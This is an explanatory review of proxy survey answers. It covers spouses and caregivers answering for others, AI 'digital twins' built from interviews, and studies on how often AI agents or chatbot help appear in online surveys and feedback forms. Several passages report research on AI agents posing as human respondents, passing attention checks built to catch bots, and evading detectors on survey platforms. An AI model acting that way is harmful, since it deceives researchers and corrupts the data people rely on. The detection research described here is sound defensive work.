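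| Difficulty reported | By people themselves | By proxies | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | 34.4% | 34.9% | 1.01 | +0.5 points |
| Feeling depressed | 65.8% | 67.9% | 1.03 | +2.1 |
| Losing interest in things | 20.8% | 23.3% | 1.12 | +2.5 |
| Walking | 33.6% | 38.9% | 1.16 | +5.3 |
| Social activities | 44.8% | 53.8% | 1.20 | +9.0 |
| Eating | 3.5% | 10.8% | 3.10 | +7.3 |
| Memory loss | 18.1% | 35.5% | 1.96 | +17.4 |
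| Making decisions | 13.8% | 39.3% | 2.85 | +25.5 |
| Managing money | 14.1% | 54.1% | 3.83 | +40.0 |

Vision shows no detectable bias here, which fits the balanced errors among the couples. But the table as a whole does not fit a simple division between facts and feelings. The gap is tiny for depression, a very private condition, and largest for managing money, which leaves evidence such as bank statements and unpaid bills.

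The ratios also exaggerate some contrasts. The ratio is 3.10 for eating and 1.20 for social activities, yet the gap for social activities is larger in percentage points. Two-thirds of people here report feeling depressed themselves, so that ratio could not rise above about 1.5 even if proxies reported depression for everyone.

Selection probably explains much of the gap on money, because people who can't manage their affairs are more likely to need someone to answer a survey for them. The researchers matched people on whether they had dementia, but not on how severe it was. The paper recommends accepting proxy answers to objective, observable or easy questions and treating answers to private or complex ones with caution. The advice is sensible, although the small gap for depression doesn't support it.

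Proxies can come close to the average score for depression without knowing who is depressed. *A Narrative Literature Review of Bias in Collecting Patient Reported Outcomes Measures* describes a study by Lapin and colleagues that compared patients' answers with those of their own caregivers. Agreement was higher on physical function, sleep and how much pain interfered with life, and lower on anxiety, depression and cognitive function. On average, caregivers reported worse health than patients did, but 16% to 24% reported better health. Feelings seem to be among the harder subjects for proxies to report accurately for individuals, even where the average is nearly right.

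### Couples and their opinions

The results from the couples in Illinois don't fit well with the view that subjective questions suffer most. By telephone, partners predicted each other's attitudes about as well as each other's behaviour, and face to face they predicted attitudes better.

There are several possible reasons. The attitudes concerned politicians, public institutions and campaign groups. Opinions like these last for years and tend to go together, so someone who knows that her husband is a conservative can guess what he thinks of labour unions. She may also share his view. Many of the behaviours were counts over a period, such as days missed from work, which people remember badly even when the count is their own. If the husband's report is partly a guess, even a wife who knows the true figure won't match it.

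Correlation is also unaffected by a constant gap, so it would be the same if every proxy rated care too low by the same small amount. The Medicare result and the couples' correlations therefore measure different kinds of error, and both can be right.

Subjective questions suffer most only in a narrow sense. In some surveys, proxies' average answers differ more from people's own on overall judgements of a service than on specific facts about it. For individual answers, the difficulty depends on whether the proxy has seen the thing being asked about or can work out the answer from what they know about the person. A proxy can infer someone's opinion of Ronald Reagan from their politics, but has little basis for inferring their opinion of last Tuesday's appointment unless something went visibly wrong.

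Proxies also have more trouble with broad questions than with narrow ones. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* describes a study in a British hospice in which care workers answered for patients while thinking aloud. They found a questionnaire on physical and mental functioning easier to answer than ones about wider well-being, and made fewer errors on it. When a question is as broad as "How satisfied are you overall?", the patient decides which parts of life to consider, and the proxy has to guess those as well as the rating.

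### How proxies reach an answer

People answering for themselves tend to think about the object of the question, while proxies tend to think about the person they are answering for. Schwarz and Wellens report an experiment in which Bickart, Menon and Schwarz had people think aloud while giving their own or someone else's attitude towards groups such as labour unions and environmental organisations. When people answered for themselves, 42.1% of responses relied on features of the group and 14% on features of themselves. When they answered for someone else, 11.1% relied on features of the group and 37.5% on features of that person.

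When proxies reason from a person's traits, their answers are too consistent. Schwarz and Wellens describe a survey in a Mannheim shopping district in which 65 people rated how much they liked three German parties and 67 others rated how much their spouses liked them. In people's own answers, liking the conservative party was almost uncorrelated with liking either of the two left-leaning parties (−0.07 and −0.05). In answers for spouses, the correlations were −0.57 and −0.41. Proxies seem to have placed the spouse on a left-right scale and inferred all three ratings from that.

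Most of the people interviewed were women, so the self-reports mainly describe women's views and the proxy reports mainly describe men's. If men's views really are more consistent, that would explain some of the difference. A follow-up with 20 couples compared answers to general and specific questions. The two were more strongly linked in the proxies' answers on six of eight subjects, though only one of these differences was clearly significant by itself.

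Proxies also anchor on their own answers. Lee, Mathiowetz and Tourangeau, in *Perceptions of Disability*, describe proxies starting with what they would say about themselves and then adjusting for known differences from the target person. In many surveys, proxies have just answered the same question about themselves, which makes anchoring easier. Anchoring works well for couples who are alike. When they differ, too small an adjustment leaves the answer somewhere between the two people's views, and a researcher who sees only that answer can't tell how much it reflects the proxy's own view.

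Two proxies can also judge by different standards. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* mentions a Dutch study in which care-home staff and relatives agreed little about the well-being of the same residents. One suggested reason is that staff compared each resident with the others, while relatives compared the resident with how he or she used to be.

Finally, proxies overestimate how stable people's behavior is. Schwarz and Wellens asked students how often they did certain things in a typical week, and for their highest and lowest weekly figures in the past month. Other students answered the same questions about their partners. On average, the highest figures were 4.4 above the typical week when students reported on themselves, but only 2.9 above when they reported on their partners. The lowest figures showed much the same pattern. In reports from 20 couples, average daily television viewing correlated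 with the previous day's viewing at 0.52 when people reported on themselves and 0.83 when they reported on their partners, presumably because most proxies hadn't noticed how the previous day was unusual.

These samples are tiny, but Lee and colleagues found something similar in a larger telephone survey that assigned self-reports and proxy reports at random. They asked about disability twice, roughly two weeks apart, to leave little time for real changes in health. Proxies gave more consistent answers than people answering for themselves. Lee and colleagues don't take this as evidence that proxies are more accurate, since people reporting on their own health account for good and bad days that a proxy doesn't see. They also note an analysis of a Census Bureau survey that suggested the opposite, though it did not compare self-reports and proxy reports cleanly.

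If proxies mainly know what is typical, they should do better on questions about longer periods, in which unusual days average out. Schwarz and Wellens found this for two of the three activities they tested. For books read for pleasure, the correlation between partners' reports was 0.14 over a recent period and 0.84 over a longer one. For days missed from work, it rose from 0.17 to 0.95. Eating out, which couples often do together, showed no such improvement. The theory is also incomplete because it predicts the best agreement on questions about what the person "usually" does, and these did worse than questions about the longer period for all three activities.

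Agreement over long periods may also just mean that both people are guessing the same way. Bickart, Phillips and colleagues, in *Predicting Others' Behavioral Frequencies*, avoided this problem by recording what people did. In their first experiment, couples separately browsed holiday options on a computer that logged every page, then planned a trip together. Each partner later reported how many options the other had looked at. The reports were too low on average, and people who had talked less about the task missed more. In a second experiment, based on everyday life, proxies were more accurate about regular behaviour and about people they were close to.

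Proxies who know little about the target person take hints from the questionnaire, so their answers can depend more on its design. In another experiment that Schwarz and Wellens describe, students reported weekly television viewing on a scale that ran either high or low. The high scale increased the share who reported over ten hours by 32 percentage points when students answered for themselves, 37 points for a close friend and 58 points for a "typical undergraduate". When people answered for a partner they lived with, the effect was about the same as for self-reports.

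### Rating a single AI response

The results of these studies suggest that ratings of AI answers will be hard to delegate, though none of the studies involved such ratings. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot to explain an error and gets two replies to choose between. She usually prefers short replies, but today she picks the long one because she has an hour to spare and wants to understand the problem. An agent that knows her past choices but not her situation today will pick the short one, just as a spouse asked about a partner's television viewing reports the usual amount.

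Over many choices, an agent that answers for someone would make her look more predictable than she is. It would probably do best on stable, general questions, such as whether she prefers plain language, and worst on whether she would give one particular reply a thumbs-up. A data vendor that treated consistency as a sign of careful work could end up favouring delegated answers over people's own. Evidence from people answering for others doesn't reliably show whether the agent's ratings would be too high or too low on average.

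An agent that reads both replies would still be judging them for itself, which is anchoring with little or no adjustment. It could assess the replies directly, as people do when they answer for themselves, whereas a relative may never have met the oncologist. But even being present may not be enough to answer for someone else. Most of the cancer caregivers always attended the appointments, yet in the first round their ratings of care matched the patients' only about as often as if they had given the top score every time. Their ratings matched more often after treatment, but they still disagreed with about a quarter of the patients on help with symptoms.

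An agent may report more accurately on the parts of an experience it can observe. It can observe the programmer copying the code, running it and closing the window, or asking the same question again in angrier words, much as a relative can see that somebody is in pain. A question about whether the code ran should therefore lose less accuracy when an agent answers it than one about how satisfied she was with the answer.

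## How well can an AI model answer for a particular person?

Researchers test AI models much as they tested spouses and relatives. The model and the person answer the same questions separately, and the researchers compare their answers. When the model works from information that one real person has supplied, researchers often call it a "digital twin". An agent that gives delegated answers does the same job as a twin, so these tests measure fairly directly how accurate delegated answers can be. Other tests give the model only a few traits, such as age, race and political party, and compare its answers with those of a whole group.

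### Agents built from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their lives and their views on society. The participants then took a personality test, played economic games for real money and answered the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. For each person, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript and told it to answer as that person would. Two weeks later they asked the participants the same questions again to see how often people repeat their own answers.

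The 2024 version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the agents were 85% as accurate at reproducing participants' answers as the participants themselves were two weeks later, not that they matched 85% of the answers. Agents that had only demographic information reached about 70% on the same measure.

Park and colleagues have since rerun the test with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. The first column below gives their results on 150 survey questions, and the other two columns are derived from it.

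| Source of the answer | Matches the person's answer | Relative to retest | Progress from most common answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model with a paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model with other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
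| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The relative figures make every method look good. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%, so an agent that is "92% as accurate as the person" is less impressive than it sounds. The last column is more informative because it counts only the accuracy that comes from information about the individual. By that standard, a model given someone's demographics barely improves on the most common answer, and one given a long interview and many survey answers closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own accuracy.

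Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 75.2% with interviews and surveys as input and 62.2% with demographics alone, so most of the gain came from information about the individual. Gradient-boosted decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, reached 72.6% using demographics and survey answers, about the same as Claude. But Claude did not need other people's answers to the target question, which is an advantage when a feedback form is new.

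A model could in principle beat the retest figure, which researchers often treat as a ceiling. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten. Two of her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because either could be the slip. A model that always gave her usual answer would match her 90% of the time. The gap between the best agents and perfect knowledge of a person's settled views is therefore probably larger than the table suggests.

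The interviews helped less with behaviour. In the economic games, the average error was 0.29 for agents with interviews and surveys and 0.27 for agents with demographics, compared with 0.21 when participants played again. The agents' choices were also closer than people's to the ones that earn the most money.

Using a newer model doesn't seem to have made interview agents much more accurate. They scored 85% of the retest figure in the 2024 version and 87% in the rerun, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes 83% from another version. The versions may not have scored the same questions, so small differences mean little. AI models improved enormously over this period, so the information an agent has about the person may matter more than the model's capability.

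### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

The General Social Survey may make language models look better at this than they are, because its questions have circulated for decades and a model may have learned the typical answers during training. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, tried to avoid this problem by including new experiments that no model could have seen. They ran 19 studies covering 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share an article or apply for a job. Each digital twin was GPT-4.1 supplied with one person's answers to 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters of text.

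The twins were 75% accurate, but this measure gives partial credit for inexact answers, so an answer 25 points off on a 100-point scale counts as 75% accurate. Random answers scored 63%, and people who repeated a different set of tasks scored 82% against their own earlier answers. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, an agent that always chose the midpoint would score 75%.

Peng and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the humans'. It averaged about 0.2 across the outcomes, so the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.2² = 0.04). For the couples in Illinois, the average correlation was between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the subject and the type of interview. The twins' average is at the bottom of that range, though the comparison is rough because the couples answered very different questions, many of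 them about habits and politics.

Peng and colleagues note that Park's group reported higher correlations because it computed them across questions for each person. An agent can do well on that measure just by predicting which statements most people agree with. A correlation across people, computed for one question at a time, is high only if the agent predicts how people's answers differ.

The 500 answers helped distinguish people from one another. Twins that used them had higher correlations than agents given only 14 demographic facts, and a conventional machine-learning model would have needed answers to the new question from about 180 people to do as well. But the extra information did not produce a statistically significant gain in accuracy. On a question about lack of control, for example, the correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 89% to 91%. Most people's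 answers were presumably close together, so an agent could come close to most of them without predicting who would score higher.

Park and colleagues found that models were clearly more accurate when given information about the person, and Peng and colleagues did not. Differences in the models, the topics and the scoring could explain this. Park's group counted exact matches on social attitudes, which their interviews covered at length. Peng's mega-study measured how far predictions were from the real answers on a wide mix of topics, some of them unlike anything in the twins' data. An agent that fills in a feedback form for a product it has just used on someone's behalf seems closer to the mega-study, since the person is unlikely to have expressed a view on anything similar.

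The earlier Twin-2K-500 project, which supplied the mega-study's panel, reported 72% accuracy, or 88% relative to retest. However, its twins reproduced known experimental effects only about half the time. Twins can therefore score well on individual answers and still get a study's conclusion wrong.

### Less variety, and bigger gaps between groups

The twins' answers varied less than the humans' in the mega-study, with a smaller standard deviation on 154 of 164 outcomes. The twins' average answer also differed from the humans' by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that one would expect roughly the same error from asking ten randomly chosen people.

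In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published its own test of whether synthetic respondents can reproduce high-quality opinion polls. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that surveys of digital twins estimate public opinion poorly and are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Pew has an interest in this result because its work depends on interviewing people, but its conclusion fits with what others have found.

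It may seem odd that AI answers can vary too little overall and still exaggerate the differences between groups. The arithmetic allows both. Suppose that two equally large groups rate a chatbot from 0 to 10. Group A averages 5.5 and group B 4.5, and within each group the standard deviation is 2.5. The total variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance of the group averages:

2.5² + 0.5² = 6.5, for a standard deviation of 2.55

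Now suppose that a model answers for everyone. It gives group A an average of 6.5 and group B 3.5, and because it treats members of a group as much alike, the standard deviation within each group is only 0.5:

0.5² + 1.5² = 2.5, for a standard deviation of 1.58

The gap between the groups has grown from 1 point to 3, while the overall spread has fallen by more than a third. The overall average is still 5, so someone who checked only that would conclude that the model had done well.

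AI models can exaggerate the differences between groups on some topics and compress them on others. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared ten surveys from the United States and Canada with the answers of three leading models, which responded as groups defined by traits such as age, education, race and income. The models rarely identified which groups differed most. They erased differences in people's reported access to services, for instance, and exaggerated others by education, sex and race. A researcher therefore can't correct the distortion by shrinking every gap by the same amount.

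Ratto also found that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Information about a group made the answers worse because the models made wrong inferences from it. The stroke patients' companions similarly did worse than the majority's choice.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a better result. Its system got the direction of group differences right 84.3% of the time, on a measure where predicting no difference would earn 50%. On questions held back from training, about 4.5% of its answers would have to change to match a group's real distribution, compared with 5.6% for an estimate that gave every group the national figure. However, these questions came from survey series that the system had seen in training. Ratto told existing models which group to answer for, so training on relevant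 survey data may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

Commercial products also do better on familiar questions. Morris, Leff and Enns tested popular industry methods in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a study for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. One system, THESEUS, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, a question that pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Newer models and access to live news did not help.

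AI models have done better at predicting the results of whole experiments. According to QUT, an Australian university, Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 American social science experiments with almost 120,000 participants, and its predictions correlated strongly with the real results. But a model can predict which of two messages will persuade more people without knowing whom either would persuade. This ability can help a researcher plan an experiment, but it is little help to an agent that has to answer for one customer.

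Accuracy also differs between groups. Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. In the mega-study, twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderate religious attendance. Ratto used only group traits, while the mega-study used hundreds of each person's own answers, so a detailed profile does not seem to solve this problem.

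### Where the comparison with human proxies holds

Like human proxies, AI models infer too much from a person's traits. When the shoppers in Mannheim answered for their spouses, they reported more consistent political views than people reported for themselves. Park and colleagues found the same pattern in agents given only demographic information. The agents' answers to different questions across a survey correlated too strongly, and their attitudes followed ideology too closely. Adding interviews and survey answers removed about 60% of both distortions, presumably because a model that has read a conservative's views on unions, for example, has less need to guess them from the person's ideology.

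Spouses and digital twins may both lean too far toward typical answers. The research on spouses concerns how much one person varies over time, and the research on twins concerns how much people differ from each other, so the twin research doesn't show that a twin also understates how much its own human varies over time. It would be surprising if it didn't.

When human proxies don't know how someone would answer, they often start from their own view, which helps when the two people are alike. A relative of someone with little schooling, for instance, probably knows what that life is like. An AI model has no such connection to the person it answers for. If it falls back on the answer its training made most likely, it will be least accurate for people whose views are far from that answer, which would fit the pattern of errors across groups.

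Human proxies seem to introduce less bias than AI models do. Proxies in the Medicare survey shifted overall ratings of care by about 0.2 standard deviations and factual answers by less, while the twins' averages were off by 0.35. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the mega-study averaged over many unrelated outcomes and ignored the direction of each error. But agents given long interviews clearly did better than guessing the most common answer, and relatives making medical decisions did not. Two hours of structured questions may therefore be more useful for predicting a person's answers than years of living with them, at least for questions on the same subjects.

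### An agent that has a log

So far these agents have worked from what people said about themselves. An AI agent that operates someone's browser or answers their email also has a record of what the person did. This weakens the comparison with human proxies, whose main handicap is not having been there. For example, if a woman gave up on a website after three attempts, her agent would have a record of it that her husband lacks, and that record may be more accurate than her own memory when a survey arrives the following week.

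An agent with a complete log could answer questions about events more accurately than the person could. A survey that asks how many times a customer contacted support, or whether the refund arrived, would probably get better answers from the log than from the customer. For these questions, researchers should check the person's answers against the log, as Moore did with benefit records.

Opinions are harder to predict. The agents in Park's study predicted attitudes much better after reading about people's attitudes, but their predictions of real choices did not improve. A log of choices may likewise do little to help predict attitudes, though neither Park's study nor the mega-study tested this. More data does not always improve predictions. In the mega-study, a summary of about 13,000 characters worked as well as the full record, which was ten times as long.

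The subject of the log also matters. The support ticket behind ServiceNow's drafts describes an event but contains little about the person who raised it. Two employees with identical tickets would get much the same draft, even if one gives everybody full marks and the other has never given anyone more than three out of five. A good delegated rating would need information about both the person and the event, and a twin built from an interview covers only the person.

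### One model, many people

An AI model can repeat the same mistake for everyone it answers for, whereas human proxies, such as relatives, make different mistakes from one another. Adding AI respondents to a survey can therefore do little to reduce its error. When Morris and colleagues increased the number of AI respondents from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7. With a random sample of real people, ten times as many respondents would have cut the sampling error by about two-thirds.

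Repeating a survey does not show whether an AI model's answers match people's. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), from the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They produced 21 artificial datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and collected three sets of human answers. The AI samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own results, but not equally good at reproducing people's. A model's results may be stable only because it repeats the same mistake, so stability is less reassuring here than it normally is to researchers.

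Giving each agent its own user's history should make the agents' errors less alike, but the evidence on how much it helps is mixed. In Park's study, interviews and survey answers removed about half of the bias in the averages. In the mega-study, 500 answers per person made the averages no more accurate than demographics did. Using a variety of models could also help, since Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresent the same group in different ways. But Morris and colleagues combined models and saw no improvement, which suggests that their models shared many errors.

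### When the agent rates its own work

An agent that books a flight and then fills in the airline's feedback form is reporting on an experience it was part of. If the form asks about the booking assistant, the agent is rating itself. Neither Park's agents nor the twins in the mega-study had done any work for the people they answered for, so their scores can't show whether an agent would rate its own work too highly or notice that its user was annoyed.

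Tests of AI shoppers come a little closer, because the model has to judge a product as well as reason about a person. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated ideas for personal-care products. The AI method reached about 90% of the reliability of the human surveys. This is a good result for invented respondents, but the study compared hypothetical answers rather than purchases. It also does not show that a model could tell which particular shopper would dislike a toothpaste, and the model had no part in making the products.

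Research on human proxies gives some reason for caution. In several studies, doctors predicted patients' wishes less accurately than relatives did, even though doctors know the treatment best. An AI agent is in a similar position to the doctors, because it has a record of the steps it completed but may wrongly infer that the user is satisfied because the task is finished.

A company could cheaply measure how well its agent answers for a particular user. The agent would predict the user's rating at the end of each task, before the user gave one, and the company would compare the two. To be useful, the predictions would have to be more accurate than always guessing the score that users give most often.

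## How often does AI answer surveys and rating tasks today?

AI agents can now complete online surveys well enough to pass for people, but researchers who look for them on survey platforms have mostly found few. More often, people take a survey themselves and ask a chatbot about some of the questions, but even this affects only about 1% of submissions in the best data so far. Nearly all the evidence concerns paid surveys, and researchers know much less about feedback forms and ratings of AI models.

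### What agents can do

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an agent that answered surveys as a new invented person in each run, with a randomly drawn age, sex, race, education, income, home state and political party. The tests included 43,800 evaluations across 139 questions. In the most quoted result, the agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials, which use questions meant to catch people who click without reading. When a question asked humans to type one thing and language models another, the agent gave the human answer every time.

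Each invented respondent's answers were believable on their own. Rent rose with income, for example, and the oldest respondents had grown-up children. The group as a whole was less convincing, because 94.3% of those over 65 owned their homes and none of those under 30 did, although some real Americans in their twenties are homeowners.

Westwood also calculated that adding 10 to 52 AI answers to each of seven national polls would have flipped its result. So few were needed because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a one-point lead is 15 people, so 16 extra answers for the other side would overturn it.

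The agent ran on o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer models far surpass, and ordinary products can now do much the same job. *Searching for survey bots* (Gasior, 2026) describes tests by the survey company Conjointly in which off-the-shelf agents such as Claude for Chrome could easily complete a typical market research survey. Conjointly could still detect them, but many feedback forms have no such checks.

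None of this shows how many agents are answering surveys. Westwood suspects that AI fraud is already happening but acknowledges that nobody has measured its scale precisely.

### The dispute over Westwood's experiment

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood conflates three cases: a person asking a language model for help with an answer, a person giving an agent a link to complete one survey, and an agent with its own survey panel account answering study after study without human involvement. In their view, Westwood showed only that the second is possible. An agent inside a panel would also need a credible account history and would have to avoid patterns that stand out when a company compares many completed surveys. They also object that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can independently check the central claims.

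The objection is partly fair, but using a real member's account is an easier way into a panel than creating a false member. The real member has already passed the identity check and built up a history. If that person starts handing surveys to an agent, the platform has to notice a change in behaviour on an account it has good reason to trust.

Some of the critics have a stake in this dispute. Their paper declares that Gordon, one of the five, works for Prolific and that Rothschild used to advise it. The journal PNAS, which had published Westwood's study, rejected the reply in May 2026, and the critics then posted it online.

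PNAS published a letter by Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (2026), which extended the warning from surveys to behavioural experiments, in which researchers measure things like reaction times. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected that bots had already taken part in one of their own experiments on Prolific, because the response times looked odd. In a response also published in PNAS, Westwood and a colleague, Frederick, wrote that AI contamination of surveys was real and substantial, and supported this with an audit of typing speed and pasting on one platform.

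In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) then reanalysed the suspicious response times, compared them with data from a similar task done offline, and concluded that the concerns were unfounded. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's group accepted that response times could not show that bots were present. The group no longer had evidence that agents had taken part in studies, but it kept its warning and strengthened the evidence that they could, using videos of bots performing three typical experiments.

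### What ChatGPT histories show

Most estimates of AI use rely on what people admit, or on software that guesses from their answers or typing. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, looked instead at what people typed into ChatGPT while taking studies. They asked Prolific workers who had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier project to share their Prolific records too. The resulting data covered 408 people who used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026.

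The researchers first compared the times of ChatGPT messages and study submissions. In 12,564 submissions (1.76%), the worker sent ChatGPT at least one message between starting and finishing the study. Some of these messages had nothing to do with the study, so the researchers used a language model to check whether ChatGPT had supplied content in each exchange that could answer part of it. It had in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% (margin of error 0.72% to 1.32%). This rate showed no detectable increase over more than three years, even though chatbots improved a lot in that time.

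The language model agreed with the lead author on 88% of the 100 overlapping submissions that the author labelled by hand. The model's mistakes can't have hidden much more use of ChatGPT, because workers who sent it no messages during a study could not have been getting its help at the time. Among the workers studied, 1.76% is therefore close to an upper limit for help that left a trace in their ChatGPT histories.

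Although so few submissions were affected, 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. Both figures can be true because these people averaged about 1,750 submissions each. Only 13.5% of them had help on 2% or more of their submissions.

The 21 workers who used ChatGPT most often, about 5% of the group, made 64% of the assisted submissions. They averaged about 217 each, compared with fewer than seven for everyone else. Without them, the overall rate would have been 0.40%. They also took far more studies than the others, and the published percentages imply that they used ChatGPT in only about one in 18 of their submissions.

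Workers mostly asked ChatGPT about particular questions rather than handing over whole studies. In 40% of assisted submissions, they sent it a single message. In the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the study's duration.

### Opinions, ratings and payment

Sehgal and colleagues found that bounded items, which people answer with a choice, a rating or an exact value, were almost as common as free text in the chatbot-assisted submissions. The percentages below add up to more than 100% because one submission can contain several kinds of question.

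| What ChatGPT helped with | Share of assisted submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Personal or subjective answers | 55.1% | 0.55% |
| Knowledge, comprehension or reasoning | 52.2% | 0.52% |
| Creative work | 11.9% | 0.12% |
| Bounded items | 52.6% | 0.52% |
| Free text | 57.5% | 0.57% |

These figures show that some people let a chatbot supply an answer that only they could know. They don't show that people are more willing to use a chatbot for opinions than for other questions. Surveys often ask for opinions, so opinions would make up a large part of the assisted answers even if workers asked for help at random. The subjective category also combines life stories, attitudes and evaluations of content, so it doesn't show how often someone asked ChatGPT which of two responses was better.

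Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of the others, so using ChatGPT carried little risk of losing payment. In 60 assisted submissions that reached a payment decision, the ChatGPT conversation included the study's instruction not to use AI, and researchers paid for all 60. They may not have noticed the AI use, or they may approve nearly everything without looking closely.

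### How far the 1% figure can be trusted

The main weakness is that Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT use, so an agent made by another company would not appear in these records. About three-quarters of the workers used another AI service, such as Gemini or Claude, more than once a month. If the workers had used these services for studies as often as they used ChatGPT, and on different submissions, the total would be about 2%.

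On the other hand, everyone in the group used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of Prolific workers in a separate survey. People who rarely use chatbots presumably get less help from them, so the rate for Prolific as a whole could be lower than 1%.

The workers were also volunteers, and people who regularly let a chatbot answer for them have a reason to refuse. Of the 2,884 people who qualified for the earlier project, 767 donated their ChatGPT histories, and 425 of those later shared their Prolific records. Reassuringly, those who declined the second request had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, but nobody can make the same comparison for people who never donated a history.

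The survey of 2,500 Prolific workers also suggests that people may underreport their own AI use. Asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. Other participants saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true, so nobody could tell which ones they meant. Lists that included AI use produced higher counts, implying a rate of 14%. Yet if the 63% who use ChatGPT weekly behaved like the workers who donated their histories to the researchers, about 43% of the whole sample would have used it on a study at least once. The donors may have been unusual, or people may forget small requests or not think of them as help.

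### Searching for agents on survey platforms

ChatGPT histories are a good source on AI-assisted answers, but they reveal little about agents that complete a whole survey. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked for such agents directly among 5,200 respondents, recruited in 13 samples from 10 platforms. Their detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents as agents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online jobs, and 1% or less on every other platform.

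Even the MTurk cases may not have involved modern AI. The flagged respondents gave inconsistent answers and showed little comprehension, which is typical of the simple scripts that have clicked through surveys for decades. When the researchers ran AI agents through the same survey, the agents did better than people on nearly every measure. Careless people were also a much bigger problem than agents. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than any effect of agents or AI help.

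The result depends on a detector that Prolific built. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by five different agents and all 124 completed by people. A detector that misses 2% of agents would still have about a one in twelve chance of catching all 125, so the test doesn't rule out a small miss rate. The test also used only five agents, one of which Prolific had made, and fraudsters may use others.

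Prolific also funded the study, and Gordon and another author work there. The company sells access to human respondents, so it benefits from a finding that agents are rare. Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had turned down an invitation to collaborate. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said that nobody could verify the claims because outsiders had no access to the detector. Gordon and Rothschild made much the same complaint about Westwood's code.

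More recently, Prolific reported in Haycraft Mee (2026), *Introducing authenticity checks*, that its detector had checked over a million submissions and flagged an even lower share, 0.04%, as the work of AI agents. On the same page, Prolific promises to refund researchers twice the cost of any agent the detector finds. The company therefore loses money on each agent it flags, but it would lose far more if researchers stopped believing its participants were human.

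Other survey companies also report low figures. *Are LLMs Taking Online Surveys?* (Martherus, 2025) found signs of Operator, an early OpenAI agent, in about 0.01% of a month's interviews at the pollster Morning Consult, but it searched only for that agent. Gasior's test for Conjointly used visual puzzles that people usually solve and AI models usually fail. It flagged 4% to 8% of 200 respondents as suspicious, or 2% to 3% at most after excluding those who had rushed. Gasior thinks most of those remaining were inattentive people, because they used a wide variety of devices, whereas an organised group of bots would probably run on similar ones.

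### The seven-platform study

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues reached a more worrying result in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, published in PNAS in October 2026. They first gave 12 tests for AI to 211 people in person and to a range of agents. Five tests separated people from agents well. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of them, while every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one. The researchers then gave the survey to 893 respondents from seven online platforms.

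| Source of respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
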